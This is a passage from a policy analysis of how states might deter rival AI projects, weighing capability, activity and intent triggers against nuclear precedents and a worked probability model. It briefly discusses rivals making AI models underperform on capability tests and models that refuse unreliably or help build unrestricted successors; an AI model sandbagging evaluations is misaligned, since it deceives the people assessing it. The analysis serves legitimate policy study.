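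Patell and Guest therefore consider reducible costs more promising, though untested for this purpose. The United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough. An American government with a decisive advantage might also take them back by force, though it would then have to strike two targets at once.

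A stronger approach is to remove the option of trampling, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". American developers might build systems that cannot design new superweapons or that always refuse to, but developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably. A harmless-looking model could also contribute to research that leads to a weapon, or help build a successor with no such limits. An adversary would have to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Proving a peaceful intention could therefore require much the same inspections as an activity trigger.

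Other measures could begin sooner. The government could ask developers to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and decisions to use force. Each measure would be weak alone, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons that AI has helped design might convince a rival that such weapons were about to appear.

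### Doubt as a help and a danger

Reassurance about intent is more likely to work when the adversary doubts that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government will fear being dominated only if it believes that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would want to use the advantage against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign government would attack if it put the chance of all three at more than 10%. If it were certain of the first two, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of hostile intent was below 10%. If it gave even odds to each of the first two, the overall chance would be only a quarter of the chance of hostile intent, so getting the latter below 40% would be enough.

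The promise might not have to be permanent either. An adversary that expects to catch up in a few years only needs to believe that the United States will hold back until then.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could realistically test such an attack and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. A Chinese leader who accepted this would have less to fear from American intentions. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly thinks an American project will make China's nuclear weapons useless may act on that belief.

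Sarah Kreps, however, thinks the main danger before AGI arrives is a long period of doubt about rivals' capabilities and intentions, because it encourages miscalculation. Patell and Guest may still be right that doubt lowers the average level of fear, but a government with little solid knowledge can change its estimate of a rival sharply after one alarming speech or misleading intelligence report.

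Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance more firmly because they think no state could trust a rival's promises about superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. But they narrow the disagreement by conceding that their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it.

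This disagreement affects how an intent trigger would work. If a deterrer ignores every peaceful statement but treats hostile ones as evidence, a rival's statements can only make it more likely to act. The rival can reassure the deterrer only by giving up the project. The deterrer is then effectively using a capability or activity trigger and always assuming hostile intent.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, but this proposal faces the same lack of trust. He admits that such promises would not be enough alone and treats them as a base for other measures.

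### Who speaks for a state?

When a government built its own nuclear weapons, foreign analysts at least knew whose intentions to study. But private companies build the most advanced American AI systems, and their leaders often talk about these systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite executives' statements as evidence that companies plan to automate AI research. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who imagined doing a decade's research in a year or a month. These remarks are good evidence of what the companies hope to do, but much weaker evidence of what the American government would do with the results.

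A foreign government may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as part of American state power. This view has some basis, since the US government has awarded contracts for military AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and it could draw the companies closer later.

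Companies can also influence what a government wants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how certain ideas became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT, including that AGI was imminent and that whoever reached it first would gain a lasting advantage. These ideas led to a strategy of stopping China from getting there first, mainly by restricting its access to chips. A Chinese analyst would therefore have had some reason to read the companies' statements as an early sign of American policy.

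The companies' statements have since changed. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments should have the power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. An analyst in Beijing could read these statements as sincere warnings, as attempts to influence regulation, or as reassurance meant partly for foreign readers.

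Governments' statements are no easier to use as triggers. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). If either country later automated such a decision, the two governments could dispute whether it had broken a promise.

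China's aims are also difficult to summarise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI and concludes that the answer is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Washington would therefore be unwise to look for a single Chinese intention that could set off a trigger. Beijing would be just as unwise to look for one in the United States, where companies and officials contradict one another in public.

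### An order to rename AI

On 29 September 2026 an American executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Agencies are therefore supposed to use the new name even for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

Suppose China had earlier announced that it would respond to any American government programme to build or deploy superintelligence. Read literally, an agency would have crossed that red line as soon as it followed the order, even though no model had become more capable and no laboratory had done anything new. Chinese officials would understand the mistake and stop treating the phrase as a warning. If Washington later announced a real project to build superintelligence, they might dismiss it as more rebranding.

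A deterrer could avoid this by defining what it means, for example a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. But it would then need to know what the American system could do, so the trigger would again depend on capability.

### From a scenario exercise to "bomb Chinese data centers"

Stokes's report received much more news coverage than most think-tank papers do, and that coverage shows how far an inferred intention can drift from the original wording.

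The CNAS report, published on 27 August 2026, recommends that officials hold a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI technology. The report argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for a desperate attack.

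Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's statement that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Wilkins also quotes a passage on sabotage that refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", a phrase that could refer to either country. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

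Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. According to the *South China Morning Post*, the source for most later coverage, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. In effect, he was asking them to define a trigger. China being on the verge of AGI would be a poor trigger, though an obvious one. Hendrycks and Khoja call AGI a vacuous threshold, and Stokes's own report warns that its arrival might be neither discrete nor observable.

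The Chinese news site Guancha reported the story the next morning. Its headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), calls the idea extremely reckless and says the think tank proposed attacking Chinese data centres. The article is more careful. It describes a public discussion of military options and concedes that a think-tank report is not a government decision, though it adds that such talk poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who objected to using how China might or might not use data centres in the future as a reason to attack them.

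Over 15 days, other coverage turned a recommendation to rehearse a decision into a recommendation to attack. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, presented the discussion as a proposal, although the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. In Wilkins's headline on 4 September, Stokes still said it was time to "consider" strikes. Headlines a week later dropped that word. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed the instruction in its title to a "Former Obama Admin Official", and the German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) said the United States was being urged to bomb the data centers.

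The label "former Obama official" is accurate but makes the idea sound more official than it was. USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) lists him on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice-president. By 2026 Stokes was speaking as a think-tank researcher, and CNAS (2025) states in another report that it takes no institutional positions.

The most forceful reply came late on 4 September from Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*. Hu, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and targets in the United States itself, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also called for a faster nuclear build-up. His stated purpose was deterrence, because he thought a firm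 enough attitude would make war less likely.

Hu acknowledged Stokes's warning that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries. But he told readers not to dismiss the idea of strikes as one man's fantasy. Stokes had worked in the White House and might return, and CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy there. Hu inferred that Stokes represented a wider circle that would do anything to preserve American dominance.

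The paper is weak evidence that Washington planned to attack. American think tanks do supply officials and ideas to later administrations, but they also publish many proposals that no government adopts, so a paper like this one would probably have appeared with or without such a plan. Official conduct at the time was evidence against one. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the episode, noted that the two governments were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety for the middle of September.

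American analysts would have the same difficulty with Hu. He wrote that he was speaking as a private person, and that officials in both countries avoid discussing such confrontations in public. An analyst could take this at face value or suspect that Beijing was glad to have a retired editor deliver a warning it could later disown, and the text of the post fits both readings.

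## How the three kinds fared in disputes over nuclear programmes

States have threatened or attacked rivals' unfinished nuclear programmes since the 1960s. These disputes are the closest precedent for deterring AI projects, and later evidence has often shown whether the threatening state had judged its rival correctly. A capability trigger depends on how soon a nuclear programme could produce a bomb, an activity trigger on what its staff are doing, such as enriching uranium, and an intent trigger on whether the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb.

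### China, 1963–64

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear installations before China could test a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was alarmed largely by China's presumed intent, because he expected Mao's government to be more dangerous once it had nuclear weapons. In 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action but did not win its support. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked strike.

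In August 1964 satellite photographs convinced American analysts that China was building a nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and that it could be ready in about two months. They still thought a test unlikely before the end of the year because they believed China lacked the material for a bomb. China tested one on 16 October, using enriched uranium rather than the plutonium the Americans had expected. A trigger based on the test site would have fired in time, but one based on the estimated supply of bomb material would have fired too late.

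On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not used them since. An attack based on Kennedy's reading of Chinese intentions would have started a war to prevent a use of nuclear weapons that has not occurred.

### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had almost finished building near Baghdad. Israel's government had inferred that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. An activity determined the date, because Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started running. Bombing it after that could spread radioactive material. Israel knew for certain only that Iraq was about to have a large research reactor. International inspections and the presence of French technicians would have made it difficult to produce plutonium there in secret.

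Defenders of the strike argue that it closed off Iraq's route to plutonium and may have kept Saddam from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes from Iraqi sources that before the attack Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. Afterwards Saddam backed a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. It concentrated on enriching uranium, and foreign intelligence agencies missed much of it until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. The strike's net effect remains disputed because nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but there is much stronger evidence that the programme became harder to detect.

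Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, but by 2003 American analysts were making the opposite error. The programme had ended in 1991, but they assumed that Saddam had revived it and interpreted ambiguous evidence accordingly. When Iraq tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, for example, most American agencies decided that these were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes suited artillery rockets. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded that month.

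The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA's historians, reports that a presidential commission judged the intelligence community to have been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons. A Senate committee added that the CIA had failed to tell policymakers how weak its information was. American investigators did find evidence that Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The analysts therefore had some basis for believing in his ambitions, but they were wrong to treat those ambitions as proof that the work was under way.

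### The 2007 estimate on Iran

Iran's programme has faced all three kinds of trigger. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that the government was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium with a share of 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so Natanz could have supplied either power stations or bombs.

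In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they no longer knew whether it intended to develop them (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), though they had high confidence that it had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003.

According to Treverton, a nearly final draft in June 2007 essentially repeated the 2005 judgement. Then new intelligence arrived, and the analysts spent months checking it, partly because they suspected that Iran had planted it. A government that had set its trigger on intent and acted on the June draft would have attacked over a conclusion that its own analysts abandoned by November.

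Few readers noticed how narrow the new finding was. A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared. How soon Iran could have a bomb depended far more on its supply of enriched uranium than on weapon design, and the estimate of that date had not changed. In November 2007, therefore, a trigger set on enrichment would have fired even though one set on weapon design would not.

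Public debate focused on the halt. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and President Bush said that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. Critics also asked how soon the agencies would notice if the work resumed, since they had taken four years to notice that it had stopped. The agencies themselves were not sure they would notice quickly. Their main finding still held up, and senior intelligence officials repeated it into 2012.

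Sabotage went ahead while the agencies debated Iran's intentions. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. It closely resembles the covert sabotage on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Nobody had told Iran what would bring on such an attack, and Iranian engineers at first took the failures for ordinary faults. So although Stuxnet could delay enrichment, Iran could not at first learn from it where a red line lay.

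### Two red lines in 2012

In January 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that Iran was trying to develop a nuclear capability and that this was a concern, but he set the red line at a later stage. "Our red line to Iran is: do not develop a nuclear weapon," he said in an interview reported in *Panetta, Dempsey Discuss Iran Situation* (Parrish, 2012). He also spoke of making sure that Iran did not decide to proceed. The American red line thus combined an activity, building a weapon, with the intent behind it.

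Israel wanted an earlier line, partly because Iran was protecting its plants. Iran had built one of them, Fordow, inside a mountain, and the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity" beyond the reach of Israeli bombs. This made security hardening itself a trigger, or at least a deadline for acting.

In September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it. He argued that Iran must not complete the second of three stages of enrichment, which would give it enough medium-enriched uranium to make a bomb after further processing. Medium-enriched here meant 20%, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs. For every atom of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 140 other uranium atoms, uranium at 20% has four, and bomb material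 has about 0.1.

UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action* explains why the Israeli leader chose enrichment as the trigger. He argued that Iran could build the rest of the bomb in a small workshop that nobody would find, whereas the enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target". He chose enrichment because Israel could observe the plants and hit them, even though enrichment alone did not make a bomb.

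BICOM, a British organisation that provides briefings on Israel, noted that the choice also let anyone follow Iran's progress towards the line in the regular reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. BICOM put the amount needed for one bomb at 225 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013) used 240–250 kilograms.

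### How Iran stayed under the Israeli line

Iran kept enriching uranium to 20% but converted much of the gas into solid oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Only the gas counted towards the line. The figures below for February and May 2013 come from Davenport and colleagues, and those for August come from the Iran Times.

| IAEA report | 20% uranium produced so far | Converted or set aside for conversion | Left as gas |
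|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 113 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 142 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 187 kg | 186 kg |

Iran's total production passed 250 kilograms, but its stock of gas never exceeded that amount. Between May and August, Iran made 49 kilograms but converted most of it, so the stock grew by only four. The Iran Times pointed out that the reactor already had enough fuel for years, so a need for fuel does not explain the conversion. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert quoted by the Israeli news site Ynetnews, thought Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

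If he was right, the line worked, because a clear and measurable threat had changed what Iran did every month. But it restrained only the quantity it covered. In the three months before the May report, Iran installed more than 500 advanced centrifuges and added almost 400 kilograms to its stock of uranium at 3.5%. It could also turn the oxide back into gas, perhaps within two weeks, though it would lose some material and struggle to hide the work from inspectors. Iran was approaching the forbidden outcome in steps that did not cross the line, a method similar to salami slicing.

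Iran then eliminated the stock under an interim agreement of November 2013, diluting about 108 kilograms and converting the remaining 100 to oxide, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*. A fuller agreement followed in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018. Iran resumed enriching to 20% and in 2021 began enriching to 60%. By 2023 it had far more than the amount in Netanyahu's line, and Israel had still not bombed the enrichment plants.

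### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, although pressure on him to do so had probably grown (Tollast, 2025, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also told senators that Iran's uranium stockpile was at its highest level and was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons (Gandhi, *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*).

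By June Iran had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel began bombing on 13 June, saying that Iran had started to turn this material into weapons, and the United States joined in nine days later with its heaviest conventional bombs. One of its targets was Fordow, which the United States could still strike 13 years after Barak's warning, so his deadline had applied only to Israel.

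Iran had passed Israel's 2012 limit years earlier, but America's own agencies judged that it had not crossed Panetta's line, because it had not decided to build a weapon. President Trump said at the time that Gabbard was wrong. She still stood by the agencies' assessment in March 2026, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*.

The bombing also prevented an inspection. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the war began that day and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

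### A second war and a lost view

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, which is a claim about capability. Gabbard contradicted him in written testimony in March, stating that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, as Hall and Schneid reported in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (2026). The head of the IAEA had said two weeks earlier that he had no evidence of Iran building a bomb.

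On the public evidence, none of the triggers had fired. Iran was not enriching, American agencies had not reported a decision to build a weapon, and without working enrichment plants Iran would have struggled to finish one in two weeks. But nobody had been able to check the 60% uranium since the first war, and Iran might have been doing undeclared work where inspectors could not go. The attack killed Khamenei on its first day. For years American analysts had judged Iran's intent largely by whether he had authorised a bomb, and they now had to start again with his successors.

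A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June that would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refused to send the material abroad. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

By November 2026 Iran had not let the IAEA into any of the nuclear sites bombed in the first war, although inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station that September. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme, and insisted that the IAEA keep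 what it learned confidential. A government that expects to be bombed has reason to fear that inspectors' reports will help an attacker choose targets.

This is awkward for MAIM, whose supporters expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Iran's earlier conduct gives them some support. The 2007 estimate attributed the 2003 halt mainly to international pressure, and Henry Kissinger suspected that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders. In 2013 Iran accepted limits on its uranium while under sanctions and an Israeli threat. But in both cases Iran had some hope that restraint would spare it an attack. Since June 2025 it has had much less hope of that, and outsiders can no longer track its uranium stockpile, which they used to follow in kilograms every three months.

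### Imminence in law

AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reports that Trump justified the second war by an "imminent threat". Gabbard told senators that only the president could decide whether a threat was imminent. The idea of imminence in the law of self-defence goes back to 1837, when British forces from Canada destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The UN Charter of 1945 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack. Others allow it to act against an attack that is about to begin, if force is necessary and proportionate,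 and the American and British governments also consider whether the state would have a later chance to prevent the attack. Few lawyers accept force against a danger that has yet to take shape, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike on Osirak. An intent trigger comes closest to meeting the imminence requirement, but only if the deterrer ties it to a decision to attack and can point to preparations under way. A stock of uranium, a powerful AI model or a general ambition to dominate would not be enough.

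### When preventive attack is likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine what might lead states to attack in a race for AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the factors they consider most important: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, the downsides of those measures, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever reaches AGI first.

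The same variables help to explain the nuclear cases. In 1964 American officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would change the balance much, and attacking a country of China's size could have led to very heavy losses. In 2012 Netanyahu told the UN that he feared Iran would use a bomb to eliminate Israel, about as large a loss as a leader can expect, and he regarded the plants as visible and still vulnerable. Each variable depends on more than the rival's programme, so two governments could see the same stockpile or data centre and reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about the losses a strike would bring or the chance of peace if the programme succeeded.

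In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They keep both judgements in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The second is more surprising, because in the usual MAIM scenario a lagging China sabotages an American project to stop the United States from pulling ahead.

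The nuclear record fits their view better than it fits that scenario. The United States had nuclear weapons when it considered attacking China and when it attacked Iraq and Iran, and Israel almost certainly had them in 1981 and 2025. None of the targets had them. These disputes are therefore better evidence of how the United States might treat a Chinese project that was catching up, the situation in Stokes's proposed exercise, than of how China might treat an American project that was ahead. How often they led to strikes is also a poor guide to how often two nuclear-armed states would attack each other.

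### What AI lacks

The Israeli red line of 2012 depended on conditions that do not exist for AI. Enriched uranium can be measured by weight and enrichment level, and physics determines roughly how much of it a bomb requires. BICOM and Davenport and colleagues gave amounts that differed by about a tenth, a small enough gap that Iran could stay well below both. Israel and Iran could also read the same figures in IAEA reports, though they agreed on almost nothing else about the programme.

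Computing power can also be counted, but the amount needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two thirds a year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, Netanyahu's 240 kilograms would have dropped to about nine within three years. Perplexity, the other candidate measure, can be gamed. No international agency inspects AI laboratories, and the one that inspects nuclear plants took decades to develop its methods.

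The IAEA could report how much uranium enriched to 20% Iran had, but not what Iran's leaders wanted it for, and American intelligence agencies changed their assessment of that between 2005 and 2007. Netanyahu did not give a number of kilograms at the UN, but anyone who knew how much uranium a bomb takes could work it out. With AI, the deterrer would be just as uncertain about intent and would have no similar quantity to measure, and nobody can yet make an equivalent calculation for an AI model.

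## Comparing the three on errors, evasion and mistaken escalation

A state that wants to deter an AI project has to choose among imperfect triggers, because nobody can measure such a project the way inspectors weighed Iran's uranium. The table rates the three kinds of trigger on observability, resistance to gaming and the risk of mistaken escalation.

| Trigger | Observability | Resistance to gaming | Risk of mistaken escalation |
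|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good for public models, poor for unreleased ones | Fair. A rival can withhold a model or make it score badly, but it cannot use an ability that the model lacks | Medium. A sound test result causes few false alarms, but the purpose may be peaceful and the alarm may come late |
| Activity | Good for large data centres, poor for automated research and new security rules | Fair for the size of training runs, poor for automated research, which a rival can approach in small steps | High. Ordinary business and protection against thieves can look like a bid for dominance |
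| Intent | Complete for declarations, very poor for private aims | Poor. Leaders can retract a statement or never make one | High. Observers infer plans from speeches, budgets and even think-tank papers |

The ratings are rough because each kind includes very different triggers. The table also isn't enough to decide whether a deterrer should prefer a trigger that harmless projects seldom set off or one that seldom misses a dangerous project, because that depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

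### When acting beats waiting

Let *q* be the probability, in the deterrer's judgement, that the rival's project is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is everything the deterrer would lose by sabotaging a harmless project, including lives and trade lost if the rival retaliates. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which is what the deterrer would lose by leaving a dangerous project alone. Acting brings an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*F*, and waiting brings one of *qM*. Acting is therefore better when

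*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The deterrer should act once the probability of danger passes 33% if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or 9% if a miss is ten times as bad.

The rule assumes that action always stops a dangerous project and has no downside for the deterrer when the project really is dangerous. It also allows only a single choice between attacking and doing nothing, although a real government could protest, start with mild sabotage or wait for better evidence.

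The assumption that an attack works matters most. Suppose instead that an attack causes a loss of *F* whatever the project turns out to be, and succeeds with probability *w*. Attacking is then better than waiting only when *q* > *F* / (*wM*). If *w* is 50%, the threshold rises from 9% to 20% for a state that fears a miss ten times as much as a false alarm. For a state that fears a miss only twice as much, it reaches 100%, so attacking would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. If sabotage would only delay a project, as MIRI expects, that is a reason to wait under any of the three triggers.

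*M* also depends on the deterrer's own AI. In a comment under Wildeford's article, a defender of MAIM argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, however advanced either is. On that view, the same test result could justify sabotage by a state that is two years behind but not by one that is two months behind.

Even people on the same side may disagree about *M*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that it gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. In terms of the rule, they gave *M*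 a higher value. But cutting those procedures short might also remove a chance to notice that an alarm is false.

Resilience has the opposite effect because it makes a miss less harmful. If the preparations in Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy reduced *M* from ten times *F* to twice *F*, the bar would rise from 9% to 33%.

### A worked example

A trigger's hit rate is the share of dangerous projects that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless projects that do. Suppose that a deterrer initially gives a rival's project a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the three triggers have the rates below.

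| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger if it fires | Chance of danger if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Activity | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Intent | 30% | 20% | 14% | 8.9% |

These rates are invented to match the ratings above. Nobody can measure the real ones yet, because there is no list of past AI projects known to have been dangerous. For capability-based triggers, spies often fail to obtain a test result, but one that shows strong capabilities is hard to explain away. For activity-based triggers, a large project is difficult to hide, but many large projects are commercial. Intent is hard to judge from what governments say, since ambitious ones may keep quiet and harmless ones may boast.

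A hypothetical set of 1,000 such projects, 100 of them dangerous, shows where the percentages come from. A capability trigger fires on 60 of the dangerous projects and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so 60 of its 105 alarms, or 57%, are correct. It does not fire on the other 895 projects, of which 40, or 4.5%, are dangerous.

Capability evidence is the best of the three for identifying dangerous projects, because so few harmless projects produce it. Activity evidence is the best for identifying harmless ones. After an activity alarm, there is still a 75% chance that the project is harmless, but if a deterrer with good surveillance finds no large data centre and no unusual training run, the chance of danger falls to less than a sixth of what it was. The estimate hardly changes whether or not the deterrer finds evidence of intent.

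When a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, only a capability alarm passes the 33% threshold for an attack. An activity alarm would justify only questions or closer surveillance. When a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%, which is below the 10% the deterrer started with, so a frightened state would attack even if no trigger had fired. It would hold back only if it found evidence that the project was harmless. The absence of an intent alarm would barely be enough, since it lowers the probability to 8.9%.

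The harm of a miss relative to a false attack also affects which trigger a state should choose if it must rely on one. Over the 1,000 projects, a state that acts on every capability alarm makes 45 false attacks and 40 misses. A state that acts on every activity alarm makes 270 false attacks but only 10 misses. With *M* at twice *F*, the capability trigger leads to much less harm, at a total of 125*F* against 290*F*. With *M* at ten times *F*, the activity trigger leads to less, at 370*F* against 445*F*. The two are equal when a miss is 7.5 times as bad as a false attack. A government that fears for its survival could therefore have a sound reason to choose the activity trigger, even though it would attack six times as many harmless projects.

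### Concealment and combined triggers

A rival that knows about a capability trigger will try to hide what its models can do. Suppose concealment cuts the hit rate from 60% to 30% and leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%. The 1,000 projects then produce 30 correct alarms and the same 45 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 57% to 40%, still above the 33% bar. The greater loss is that the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring. The trigger now misses 70 of the 100 dangerous projects, so a project that sets off no alarm has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, up from 4.5%.

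Concealment would weaken an activity trigger more, if a rival could manage it on the same scale. If it halved the trigger's hit rate to 45%, the chance that a project is dangerous when the trigger hasn't fired would rise from 1.6% to 8%, and the trigger would lose its main strength. Large training runs would be hard to hide this well, but automated research would be much easier.

The possibility of concealment also hurts honest rivals. If a deterrer suspects that a rival has learned to make models underperform on tests, it will discount even a genuine low score, and a rival that has concealed nothing will have no easy way to prove it.

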